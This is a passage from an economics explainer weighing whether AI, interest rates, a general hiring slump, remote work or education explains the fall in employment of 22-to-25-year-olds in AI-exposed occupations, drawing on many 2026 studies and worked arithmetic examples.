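They imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For one year, employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody. With 100 workers at each age, and the 65-year-olds retiring, the numbers change like this:

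| Age | Before the freeze | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100 | 0 |
| 23 | 100 | 100 |
| 24 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 |
| **All aged 22–25** | **400** | **300** |
| All aged 26–30 | 500 | 500 |
| All aged 31–65 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

The youngest group shrinks by 25%, although nobody in it lost a job. Everyone is a year older, and no new 22-year-olds have joined. The older groups stay the same size because as many people age into each one as age out of it. Total employment falls by only 2.3%. Someone who saw only the age groups might conclude that employers were avoiding young applicants, even though they had treated all applicants the same.

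A complete freeze is rare. A more realistic case is a lasting cut of 20% in hiring, with 80 people entering each year instead of 100. If everyone enters at 22 and nobody leaves early, the group aged 22 to 25 goes from 400 to 380 after a year, then to 360, 340 and finally 320. It shrinks by 5% a year for four years, and only then has the full 20% cut worked its way through. For a group that spans four ages, the rule is:

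shortfall after *t* years = cut in hiring × *t* / 4, for up to four years

Real beginners also quit and lose their jobs, which speeds this up. Suppose again that 40 in every 100 leave the group each year and employers cut hiring from 40 to 32. The group has 92 people after one year and about 87 after two (92 × 0.6 + 32). The table compares the two cases.

| Years after a 20% cut in hiring | Shortfall if nobody leaves early | Shortfall if 40 in 100 leave each year |
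|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |
| 4 | 20% | 17% |

In both cases employment keeps falling for years after hiring has stopped falling. Iscenko and Curto Millet use this delay to link the decline in employment among young workers from late 2022 to a slowdown in hiring that began earlier that year. Because of the delay, a chart of employment is also a poor guide to when employers changed their behaviour.

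Ageing alone should shrink the youngest group in every occupation, exposed to AI or not. It produces a gap between occupations if hiring fell further in the exposed ones, as Iscenko and Curto Millet say it did. It could also produce one if hiring fell equally everywhere, because people enter different jobs at different ages. If everyone in a trade starts at 18, a one-year hiring freeze leaves it with no 18-year-olds, but it still has all its workers aged 22 to 25, because last year's 21-year-olds have replaced the people who turned 26. In an occupation that takes graduates at 22, the same freeze removes a quarter of the 22-to-25 group, which creates a 25% gap without any AI or difference in hiring.

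Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could happen, since exposed jobs more often require a degree. To check, they looked at occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, where people in exposed and less exposed jobs start at more similar ages. Employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed of these occupations and grew in the least exposed, and a gap was visible among workers up to age 30. The researchers found a similar pattern among workers aged 18 to 21, although that sample is smaller and more volatile.

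The check on jobs that need no degree is a good reply to the argument about starting ages, but it does not answer the claim that hiring fell further in exposed occupations for reasons other than AI. The economists' finding that the rate at which workers age out of the group barely changed does not answer it either, because Iscenko and Curto Millet assume a constant rate. In their account, the number of people entering the group changed.

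### Little hiring and little firing

The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) uses "low-hire, low-fire" for a labour market in which firms keep their staff but recruit few new people. Such a market can look healthy. In a 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr noted that US job creation had been near zero over the previous year while unemployment was close to its normal long-run level.

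The national hires rate, the number of people hired each month as a share of employment, fell from 4.4% in spring 2022 to 3.3% in March 2026, according to the Economic Policy Institute's twelve-month averages. It was last that low in 2013 and 2014, when the country was still recovering from the 2008 financial crisis. The rate at which people left their jobs fell from 4.0% to 3.3% over the same period, largely because fewer people quit.

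A hiring slump does little harm to people who already have jobs, but people looking for their first one depend on new openings. From April 2023, when the labour market was at its tightest, to December 2025, the share of 18-to-24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the share among people aged 25 to 64 rose by 0.15 points.

Dallas Fed findings are also consistent with a general hiring slump. The bank found no increase in the number of young workers moving from jobs in highly exposed occupations into unemployment. For unemployed young people from those occupations, the chance of finding work fell much as it did for other groups. But this comparison provides little evidence about graduates who have never had a job.

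In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens try to measure how much of the decline the slump explains. They used CPS records to relate each person's chance of having a job to conditions in that person's state in the same month. They included five conditions:

- the number of job openings
- the number of postings that ask for AI skills
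- manufacturing employment
- the size of the foreign-born population
- women's employment in the federal government

Falling job openings accounted for the largest share of the decline in young people's employment. Rising demand for AI skills accounted for about 45% of that decline and a third of the rise in youth unemployment. Rodgers and Kassens conclude that the business cycle is still the main cause, but 45% is a large share for a factor they describe as secondary.

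The results for recent graduates are a reason for caution about the exact shares. The share of recent graduates with a job fell by 3.2 points. In the model, job openings account for a fall of 2.6 points and AI skills for a fall of 0.8, but the decline in manufacturing accounts for a rise of 2.2 points, and it is hard to see why that decline would help graduates find work. Together the five factors predict a fall of only 1.1 points, about a third of the actual fall.

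The analysis is limited as evidence about AI in two other ways. Its AI measure counts employers that ask for AI skills and, as the St. Louis economists say, does not capture whether firms use AI to automate jobs. An employer that uses a chatbot instead of hiring a junior is not counted, and may add to the fall in openings, which the model counts as part of the business cycle. The analysis also compares young people with older people, not exposed occupations with others. It therefore helps explain why the job market is bad for 22-year-olds, but not why it is worse for trainee accountants than for trainee cooks.

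Canada has a similar slump, but it has hit teenagers hardest. Royer and Tapp (2026) found in *The Weakest Link* that weak hiring, not job loss, caused more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment there. The unemployment rate for teenagers passed 20% in the second quarter of 2026, against 10% for people aged 20 to 24. Canadian teenagers mostly work in shops, restaurants and hotels, where there are many tasks a language model cannot do, such as stocking shelves.

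If the United States were only having a hiring slump, young Americans in low-exposure jobs might be expected to struggle too, but their employment in the ADP sample grew by about 10%. The comparison with Canada is loose, because Canada also had a rapid rise in temporary residents competing for the same jobs. Royer and Tapp themselves find that the business cycle cannot fully explain what has happened to teenagers since mid-2024.

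### Testing for interest rates directly

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied to the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). They used estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020) of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to changes in monetary policy. Occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, the opposite of the pattern expected if rates were behind the gap. Construction employment, for example, is highly sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI.

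The Stanford economists then split occupations at the median sensitivity to interest rates. In both halves, employment of young workers fell behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. The August 2026 revision adds rate sensitivity as a control in its regression of employment growth on exposure. For workers aged 22 to 25, growth in the most exposed quintile trailed growth in the least exposed by 17.9 percentage points without the control and 17.8 with it. In the panel of firms that starts in 2021, the control reduced the gap slightly more, from 19.3 to 17.4 points.

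A control is only as good as its measure, and this one has several weaknesses:

- Zens and colleagues estimated sensitivity from changes in monetary policy before 2020, and most of the effect they captured runs through industries that produce goods. The 2022 rises may have worked differently, for instance by cutting off investment in software companies.
- The estimates use broader occupational groups than the AI exposure scores, so a group could contain both sensitive and insensitive jobs.
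- They do not separate workers by age, although beginners may be more sensitive to rates than their senior colleagues.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge all three. If the measure misses most of the harm that the 2022 rate rises did to office work, the estimate would barely change even if rates were an important cause. The test therefore rules out an explanation that hardly anyone had proposed, that exposed jobs suffered because they resemble construction.

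Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same 2020 study for the opposite conclusion, because it found that monetary policy has a larger effect on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Both readings can be correct, because the jobs that were easy to automate before language models included a great deal of routine factory work, which the newer exposure scores do not identify as exposed.

Meng and Chen tried to build their own interest-rate test but could not get a usable one, because their measure was only weakly related to rates and ranked occupations in the opposite order from what theory predicts. They conclude that they cannot rule out monetary policy. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, estimates that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of the decline.

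### Evidence from Sweden

Sweden offers a cleaner comparison because its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used 4.6 million Swedish job advertisements to see whether the fall in postings followed the rate rises or ChatGPT. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the rest.

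After the first rate rise, postings in the exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to the others. After ChatGPT's release they fell by a further 6%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). This pattern supports Iscenko and Curto Millet, but it depends on how the researchers score exposure. When they used the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, the fall was about 2% after the rate rise and 9% after ChatGPT's release.

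Lodefalk and colleagues also measured each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates by how much its job postings fell between early 2022 and the months just before ChatGPT's release. This measure uses the actual 2022 rate rises, so it avoids the main weakness of the Stanford control. They found no correlation between this sensitivity and AI exposure (r = 0.04), although a measure based on a few months of postings is noisy.

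They then used records of everyone employed in Sweden, with firm-time effects to remove any effect of interest rates on a whole company. By early 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to other occupations, while employment of workers over 50 had risen by 1.3%. So interest rates may have started a hiring slump, and firms may also have shifted away from beginners.

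The Swedish result also has problems. The groups already differed before 2022 by about as much as the average effect after ChatGPT, though the earlier trend for young workers ran in the opposite direction. The register of workers' occupations ends in 2023, and Lodefalk and colleagues attribute part of the later acceleration to missing matches.

### Why hiring did not recover

The Federal Reserve last raised rates in July 2023 and began cutting them in September 2024. But the kept-pace gap continued to widen, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues count as evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

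The ageing arithmetic weakens this reply. Suppose hiring of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 22% relative to hiring in other jobs in late 2022 and stayed at that level. If nobody leaves early, the rule above gives a shortfall of about 15% in July 2025 and 20% in June 2026, close to the observed 15% and 19%. If 40% leave each year, it gives 16% and 18%. One lasting cut in hiring in late 2022 can therefore produce almost all of the widening.

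Interest rates do not explain why the cut in hiring lasted. Once borrowing became cheaper, hiring in rate-sensitive jobs should have at least partly recovered, and new recruits would have begun to refill the youngest group. But the national hires rate has stayed at about 3.3% since early 2025. A low-hire, low-fire market can persist for other reasons, such as uncertainty or workers' reluctance to quit, so a general slump explains the lasting cut better than interest rates do. However, interest rates better explain why exposed jobs fared worse than others.

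In their February note, the Stanford economists say that once they control for changes affecting whole firms, the decline in AI-exposed jobs becomes notable only in 2024. They say factors other than AI probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. This would leave interest rates and the post-pandemic slowdown with a larger role in 2022 and 2023 than in the years since.

The next year of data should help show whether hiring dropped once or kept falling. Under the arithmetic above, a single cut that began in late 2022 should have affected the whole 22-to-25 age group by about the end of 2026, and the gap should then level off at a little over 20%. If it keeps widening well beyond that in 2027, employers must have cut their hiring of beginners in exposed jobs again, long after rates began to fall.

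## The case for remote work and education

Working from home spread suddenly in 2020 and is most common in the office jobs that score high for AI exposure. Americans worked from home on 5% of workdays in 2019, more than 60% during the pandemic and 25% in May 2026, according to Harvard economist David Deming's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026).

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that economists have been too quick to blame AI, because studies that rank occupations by AI exposure also pick up the effects of remote work. Education raises a similar problem, because exposed occupations employ more graduates.

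### Training beginners at a distance

Lambert and Schindler's model treats a beginner as an investment. A junior worker takes up some of a senior colleague's time now and may become a senior worker later. The value of one more junior to the firm is:

value of a junior = (yearly surplus + promotion rate × value of a senior) / (interest rate + promotion rate + departure rate)

A junior's yearly surplus is the value of their output minus pay and supervision costs. Suppose it is $8,000, a senior worker is worth $100,000 to the firm, a quarter of juniors become seniors each year, another quarter leave, and the interest rate is 5%. A junior is then worth (8,000 + 25,000) / 0.55 = $60,000. If remote work adds $5,000 a year in supervision costs and slows learning so that only a fifth are promoted each year, the value falls to (3,000 + 20,000) / 0.50 = $46,000. In the model, firms hire juniors and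 seniors in proportion to their value when recruitment costs are the same for both. The junior share of hires would therefore fall from 37.5% to 31.5%, even without AI.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) provides direct evidence for the mechanism from software engineers at one Fortune 500 company. Engineers who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, and younger workers lost the most when they were apart. Lambert and Schindler put the gain in feedback at 18.3%. Senior engineers wrote more code at home because they spent less time mentoring, so a firm that looks only at this quarter's output may not notice the lost feedback.

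The company also hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. It went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, but kept choosing experienced people for teams spread over several locations. AI doesn't easily explain that difference between teams. But this evidence comes from one employer, and software teams review each other's code in writing, which makes feedback unusually easy to count.

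Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. They found that unemployment rose more for young graduates than for older ones mainly in occupations that people can do remotely, and much less so in other occupations. The difference remained when they held AI exposure constant. The 64% is a rough calculation, though, and could include the effects of other things that hurt young people in desk jobs.

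### What happens to the AI estimate

Lambert and Schindler use two datasets covering the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The first, from the data company Revelio Labs, has 243 million new hires, taken mostly from LinkedIn profiles. Revelio sorts jobs into seven levels of seniority, and Lambert and Schindler count the bottom two as junior. The second, from Lightcast, has 407 million job postings, which they use to measure the share of vacancies that ask for no more than three years' experience.

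One measure of an occupation's exposure to remote work is the share of its 2021 and 2022 job postings that offered a hybrid arrangement or at least one day a week from home. Eloundou and colleagues provide scores for exposure to AI. Across 683 occupations, the rankings on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and electricians and cleaners are near the bottom.

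The economists then compared 2023–2025 with 2017–2019, first across occupations within states or regions and then across firms. The table gives the change in each outcome, in percentage points, associated with one extra standard deviation of exposure.

| Outcome and comparison | Remote work alone | Remote work, AI included | AI alone | AI, remote work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by region and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
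| Junior share of hires, by firm | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Postings asking for three years or less, by region and occupation | −1.04 | −1.12 | −0.63 | +0.11 |
| Postings asking for three years or less, by firm | −1.29 | −1.17 | −1.03 | −0.15 |

When remote work and AI are considered together, remote work keeps most of its effect and none of the four AI estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the two look like similarly good explanations when considered separately.

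The reason is a standard problem called omitted-variable bias. The figures in the first row imply that an occupation one standard deviation higher in AI exposure is about 0.65 standard deviations higher in remote-work exposure. The estimate for AI alone therefore includes 0.65 of the remote-work effect:

−0.41 + 0.65 × (−1.42) ≈ −1.34

The 95% confidence interval for the remaining AI estimate runs from about −1.1 to +0.3, so the AI effect could still be nearly as large as the original estimate.

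Lambert and Schindler tested the result in several ways. Remote work stayed significant when they removed each major occupational group in turn, including computing. When they paired two measures of remote work with three of AI, remote work had the larger estimate in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also ran simulations in which AI was the true cause but its score was badly measured. Even when the score contained as much error as real information, the simulations wrongly favoured remote work only 4.8% of the time.

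Lambert and Schindler then matched firms with similar exposure to both remote work and AI, and found that the junior share of hires fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points more at firms that had advertised any remote jobs in 2021–2022. Actual job ads are better evidence than an occupational score, although firms that offer remote work may differ in other ways. The study had no comparable record of which firms adopted AI, so it could not run the same test for AI.

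The main comparison is also uneven because the remote-work score measures what employers did in 2021 and 2022, while the AI score is a model's 2023 assessment of what was possible. Observed behaviour might well predict hiring better than an assessment of what is possible, whichever technology mattered more. Two of the three comparisons in which AI had the larger estimate used a measure of whether people *could* do a job from home, which is more like the AI score.

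Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested whether unemployment among recent US graduates in summer 2026 was related to AI exposure or to the availability of remote work. They found some evidence of a link with remote work.

### The Stanford replication

In the ADP sample, remote work explains little of the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own data reduced the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. When they instead controlled for whether people can do the job from home, the gap was 17.3 points.

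They also looked separately at occupations that people can and cannot do from home, and in both groups employment of young workers grew more slowly in the more AI-exposed occupations. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, for example, have high AI exposure but mostly need to be on site. Remote work can't directly explain a decline in those jobs, though other causes, such as ordinary software, could.

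The Stanford economists then repeated Lambert and Schindler's region-and-occupation analysis with the ADP data and got almost the opposite result. By 2025, the junior share of hires was 1.06 points lower for each standard deviation of AI exposure when they looked at AI alone, and 1.52 points lower when they also included remote work. The remote-work estimate changed from −0.32 alone to +0.59 with AI included.

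The Stanford economists attribute the disagreement to the data, and two differences stand out:

- Lambert and Schindler's hires come from online career profiles, which overrepresent office workers and which Revelio Labs adjusts to compensate. The ADP hires come from payroll records, mostly at larger US firms.
- Lambert and Schindler define a junior hire by the level of the job and the person's work history. The Stanford economists define one by age.

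The difference in countries matters less, because Lambert and Schindler found the remote-work effect on junior hiring in each of the four countries separately.

The definition of "junior" could matter a great deal. About 67% of US hires in 2019 were junior by Lambert and Schindler's measure, a far larger group than people in their early twenties. A 40-year-old who takes a low-level job may count as junior for them but not for the Stanford economists, while the reverse may be true of a 25-year-old with three years' experience who moves into a mid-level job. If remote work makes firms prefer people already trained elsewhere, it could reduce the share of hires who are junior by seniority more than the share who are young. Neither team has published a test that applies both definitions to the same hires.

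The replication also shows that the junior share in exposed occupations was already changing before the pandemic. With remote work included, the AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59 relative to 2019, the base year. Measured from 2018, the 2025 estimate would be about −0.93 instead of −1.52. The link with AI remains in the ADP data, but its size depends heavily on the base year.

The gap in young employment is between age groups, so the Stanford test bears on it more directly, and it makes remote work unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lambert and Schindler still have the better evidence on why employers now ask for more experience, and they limit their claim to the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025.

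### Remote work first, then AI

Deming thinks remote work and then AI damaged entry-level jobs. Large professional firms used to hire graduates who were not immediately useful, because some would become senior staff. In 2019 the consulting firm Deloitte trained nearly 10,000 graduates and 4,300 interns through a $300 million programme. Entry-level jobs at these firms combined routine work with an apprenticeship, and Deming argues that remote work weakened that combination in several ways.

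Remote work made mentoring harder and let firms recruit experienced people from much further away instead of training their own. In 2019, fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace, whereas more than 12% of new hires now do. Remote work also moved office routines into support tickets, shared documents and chat threads, a standard digital form that let AI do more of the work. Deming compares this to the shipping container, which put loose cargo into standard boxes that machines could move.

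In *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), Gregor Schubert of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared firms' remote hiring during the pandemic with their later hiring for generative AI skills. Schubert found that firms that took up remote work were more likely to invest in AI afterwards.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. The hypothetical trainee described earlier costs a firm $60,000 a year and provides $45,000 of routine work and $25,000 of later benefit. Suppose remote work adds $6,000 to the cost of training, and AI reduces the value of the routine work to $38,000.

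| Situation | Cost | Benefit | Does the firm hire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | $60,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| Remote work only | $66,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| AI only | $60,000 | $63,000 | Yes |
| Both | $66,000 | $63,000 | No |

In this example, the trainee loses the job only because both changes happen, so asking what percentage of the loss is due to AI makes no sense.

Schubert's finding also complicates Lambert and Schindler's result. If firms that went remote adopted more AI afterward, a measure of remote work will pick up some of AI's effect. The remote-work estimate would then be too large and the AI estimate too small. A near-zero AI estimate would therefore be weaker evidence that AI did nothing, though this doesn't show that the original AI estimate was right.

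Deming does not think AI is inherently worse for young workers than for older ones. For that to be true, AI would have to be good enough for junior tasks but not senior ones, and Deming doubts this can last if AI keeps improving.

### What happens when education is included

Controlling for education reduces the Stanford estimate more than any other control. The economists controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who had a degree in 2017, so that they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. The table shows how much more slowly employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, with standard errors in brackets.

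| Sample | No controls | With graduate share | With graduate share, interest rates and remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms present since 2018 | −0.18 (0.04) | −0.09 (0.05) | −0.08 (0.06) |
| Firms present since 2021 | −0.19 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.08) | −0.05 (0.08) |

The estimate halves in the first sample, where it is only marginally significant, and falls by more than two-thirds, to −0.06, in the second, where it is no longer significant. But it also becomes much less precise. The 95% confidence interval in the second sample runs from about −0.21 to +0.09, which includes both no effect and the full original estimate.

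Part of the difficulty is that few occupations are similar enough to compare. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has a graduate share above 35%, so the data contain no low-exposure equivalent of accountancy. Controlling for education therefore relies on comparisons in the middle of the range and on assumptions about how employment varies with education.

Even with a precise estimate, it would not be clear whether including education makes the answer better or worse. Two simple causal diagrams show why. In the first, education is a confounder:

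AI exposure ← graduate occupation → pandemic schooling or a weak graduate market → fewer young hires

Graduate occupations have high AI exposure, but they lose young workers for a reason other than AI. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between 15 and 19 when schools closed in March 2020. If employers now find young graduates less prepared, or if there are too many of them for the jobs available, comparing occupations with similar graduate shares removes either effect, and the smaller estimate is the better one.

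In the second diagram, education is a sign of the work that AI can do:

graduate occupation ← work based on written knowledge → AI does beginners' tasks → fewer young hires

Formal education matters here because it teaches the codified knowledge that language models have also learned. The graduate share and the exposure score both imperfectly measure how much an occupation relies on that knowledge. Including both in a regression splits the effect of AI between them, so the AI estimate leaves out the part assigned to education.

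The split can be large. Suppose reliance on written knowledge varies across occupations with a variance of 1, and the exposure score and the graduate share each measure it with independent random error of variance 0.5. An estimate using only the exposure score would recover 1/1.5, or 67%, of AI's true effect. Adding the graduate share would cut the estimate by two-fifths, to 1/2.5, or 40%, of the true effect, even though AI was the only cause.

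Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without education as the ends of a range, roughly 9 to 18 points in their main sample. This is reasonable, but the ends aren't strict bounds, because other confounders could mean the true effect is below 9 points.

Splitting occupations by their share of graduates gives evidence for both diagrams. Where more than 70% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed occupations. A general problem for graduates would produce this pattern, although nearly all these occupations have some AI exposure, so there is less contrast to find. But the gap between more and less exposed occupations also appears where few workers have degrees, which a problem affecting only graduates would not explain.

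Later data could also test whether pandemic schooling explains the hiring shortfall. If those school years left people less prepared, the shortfall should follow them into their late twenties, whereas if AI is doing beginners' work, the shortfall should remain among whoever is 22 to 25 at the time.

### Young people without degrees

*AI and Young-adult Jobs* (Ozimek and Goldschlag, 2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, shows that unemployment rates are a misleading way to compare graduates with other young workers. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, and more young adults without degrees had stopped looking. Much of the public discussion still assumes that the problem is specific to graduates, because their unemployment rate has risen more than that of other young workers.

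Ozimek and Goldschlag instead used the employment rate, the share of everyone aged 22 to 25 who has a job. It fell for both graduates and non-graduates, slightly more for non-graduates. Excluding people who were still studying made the result for non-graduates slightly worse. Tedeschi (2026), in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, reports the same pattern in more recent figures. In September 2026, 88% of graduates aged 22 to 26 had a job, about one percentage point lower than three years earlier. Since December 2019, the employment rate has fallen slightly more for young non-graduates than for young graduates, while the rate for those aged 30 to 49 has recovered.

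Unemployment rose by similar amounts among young graduates and young non-graduates over the last two to three years. This is a problem for the AI explanation, because young non-graduates do much less of the work that AI can do. The Economic Policy Institute puts average AI exposure at 1.00 for young graduates and −0.61 for young non-graduates, on a scale that combines several exposure measures. AI may have replaced some call-centre and data-entry workers, but Ozimek and Goldschlag calculate that these occupations employed only about 3% of young workers between 2018 and 2021.

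The finding also weakens the idea that education is a confounder. If young people without degrees did at least as badly as graduates, a weak graduate market cannot be the main reason young workers are struggling. The finding fits better with a general hiring slump, which may have affected all young workers while AI or remote work changed which jobs they lost.

AI could still hurt non-graduates indirectly, if graduates who can't find office jobs take work that doesn't require a degree. There is little evidence of this so far. The share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly in three years, according to New York Fed figures cited by the Economic Policy Institute, and is still lower than in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

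## When the decline began, and whether past recessions looked the same

The decline in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI should have begun in 2020 if remote work caused it, in March 2022 if interest rates did, and in November 2022 at the earliest if AI did. If the decline began before employers could use language models, something else must have started it. If similar declines followed earlier recessions, the pattern is not specific to AI.

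### The order of events

Employers cut vacancies before they cut hiring, and employment falls later still, so vacancies are the best guide to when employers decided to hire less.

| Date | Young workers and exposed jobs | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | Young employment in the most exposed jobs peaks relative to the least exposed | Most office work moves home |
| Mid-2021 | New graduates start fewer exposed jobs than earlier classes did | Remote work persists; interest rates are near zero |
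| Early 2022 | Vacancies in the most exposed jobs peak in March and April; unemployment claims from exposed occupations start to rise | The Fed begins raising rates in March |
| November 2022 | Young employment in exposed jobs is back to its 2018–19 position and still falling | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| First half of 2023 | Young software engineers and customer service workers have had almost half of the fall in employment recorded by 2025 | In March, OpenAI lets companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software |
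| July–August 2023 | Employment continues to fall | The Fed makes its last rate rise; OpenAI launches ChatGPT Enterprise, which adds data protection for companies |
| 2024 | Young employment in exposed jobs falls noticeably behind within individual firms | The Fed begins cutting rates in September |

Iscenko and Curto Millet see timing as the main weakness of the AI explanation. For AI to have caused the fall up to June 2023, employers would have had to choose a tool, secure their data, redesign the work and cut hiring in about six months. The model available then often made up facts, and OpenAI did not yet sell a version for companies. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. By the third quarter of 2025, the share was still only 12%.

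The survey probably understates use, because employees can use a chatbot without their employer adopting one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of US workers use AI. But informal use by staff probably wouldn't lead employers to cancel graduate recruitment within months. The timing argument is strong for 2022 and early 2023 but much weaker from 2024 onwards, when companies had usable tools.

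### Vacancies fell first

In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), New York Fed economists used an event study to test when the decline began. For each quarter, they estimated the gap in vacancies between occupations with an observed exposure score of at least 0.2 and all other occupations, relative to the gap in the third quarter of 2022. They controlled for each occupation's usual level of vacancies and for changes common to the whole economy. If AI caused the gap, the estimates should stay near zero until ChatGPT's release and then fall.

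The economists found instead that exposed occupations had been losing ground since before 2022, with no clear further break afterwards. Vacancies in exposed jobs peaked in spring 2022, but they were already declining relative to those in other jobs. This timing makes the decline harder to explain by interest rates as well as by AI, because the Fed had not yet raised rates when it began.

The gap in vacancies stopped growing after 2023. The economists consider this inconsistent with AI gradually displacing exposed occupations, and conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main driver. But a stable gap in vacancies can still widen the gap in employment, because a single lasting cut in hiring continues to reduce employment in the youngest age group for up to four years.

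Liberty Street Economics, like Iscenko and Curto Millet, uses Lightcast vacancy data, so the two sets of results are not independent. They are based on different exposure scores, which suggests that the early start of the decline does not depend on the choice of score, although the timing in the Swedish data did.

In Texas, by contrast, the Dallas Fed found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, job openings fell in occupations whose tasks generative AI can automate, and established firms shifted their job postings away from those occupations. Texas may differ from the rest of the country, or the Dallas Fed's exposure measure, which is based on what AI tools have been observed to do, may count different jobs as exposed. The decline could also have begun earlier, in spring 2022.

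### Unemployment claims and new graduates

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that the decline began early. A gift from Microsoft, which sells AI, helped fund the work. The researchers estimated monthly "unemployment risk" from January 2015 to October 2025 by comparing the number of people claiming unemployment insurance in each state and broad occupation group with the number employed there.

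Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually have a 20% to 80% lower unemployment risk than workers in jobs like construction, depending on the quarter. This advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when these workers could work from home, then shrank quickly from early 2022. In some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. Risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release, although any effect of AI should have begun to raise it then.

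An earlier AI product is unlikely to explain the early rise. GitHub Copilot, which completes code, became publicly available in June 2022, but risk also rose in office administration, architecture and law. If employers had cut hiring because they expected better AI, risk should have kept rising as the tools arrived. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

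The researchers then tested whether interest rates could account for the change. Without rates in the model, exposure had a large and significant link to unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the Fed's rate, the link was no longer significant. This is limited evidence that rates explain the change, because rates were low for most of the years before ChatGPT and high for most of the time since, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

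Unemployment claims are also a poor measure of entry-level hiring, since a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim benefits. The claims data cover all ages and only 22 broad occupation groups. They show that exposed occupations were in trouble before ChatGPT, but they don't show when employers stopped hiring beginners.

To study beginners, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class they calculated how over- or under-represented it was among people starting the most exposed tenth of jobs:

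job gap = 100 × (class's share of exposed jobs started − class's share of all jobs started) / class's share of all jobs started

Suppose the class of 2022 accounts for 10% of all job starts in a given month and 12% of starts in the most exposed jobs. Its gap is 100 × (12 − 10) / 10, or +20. The gap followed almost the same path for each class from 2013 to 2020. These classes were over-represented in exposed jobs for about four months after graduating, and the advantage had faded by about six months. The gaps for the classes of 2021 and 2022 fell significantly below this path both before and after ChatGPT's release, and the release changed little.

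The class of 2021 was already behind in its first few months of work in mid-2021, when interest rates were near zero and no employer had ChatGPT. Of the three proposed causes, only remote work was present by then. Competition from graduates delayed by the pandemic may also explain the shortfall. Recent classes were also under-represented in better-paid jobs generally, not just in exposed jobs.

When the researchers counted only jobs that started within 12 months for every class, graduates of 2023 whose first job was exposed to AI found work faster than their classmates, by about the same margin as before the pandemic. Without that limit, exposed graduates of 2023 and 2024 appeared to take longer than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years, which seemed to support the AI explanation. That result was an artefact of the career records ending in December 2024, which meant the researchers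 could follow recent classes for less time.

A finding about pay fits an AI explanation better. Before December 2022, a one-standard-deviation increase in the AI exposure of a graduate's first job was associated with a salary 0.089 standard deviations higher. Afterwards the premium was 0.027, about 70% smaller. But this comparison splits the data at ChatGPT's release, a method Frank and colleagues criticise in other studies because it makes it impossible to separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at about the same time.

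### Within firms, the decline starts later

When the Stanford economists compare workers inside the same firm, the decline begins well after ChatGPT's release. Their event study models the number of young workers in each firm, exposure quintile and month as:

log(expected employment) = usual level for that quintile at that firm + firm-wide change that month + γ

The firm-time effect represents the firm-wide change, and γ measures how far employment in a quintile has moved since November 2022 relative to the least exposed quintile. The date when γ moves away from zero is when firms began to treat young workers in exposed jobs differently from their other young workers.

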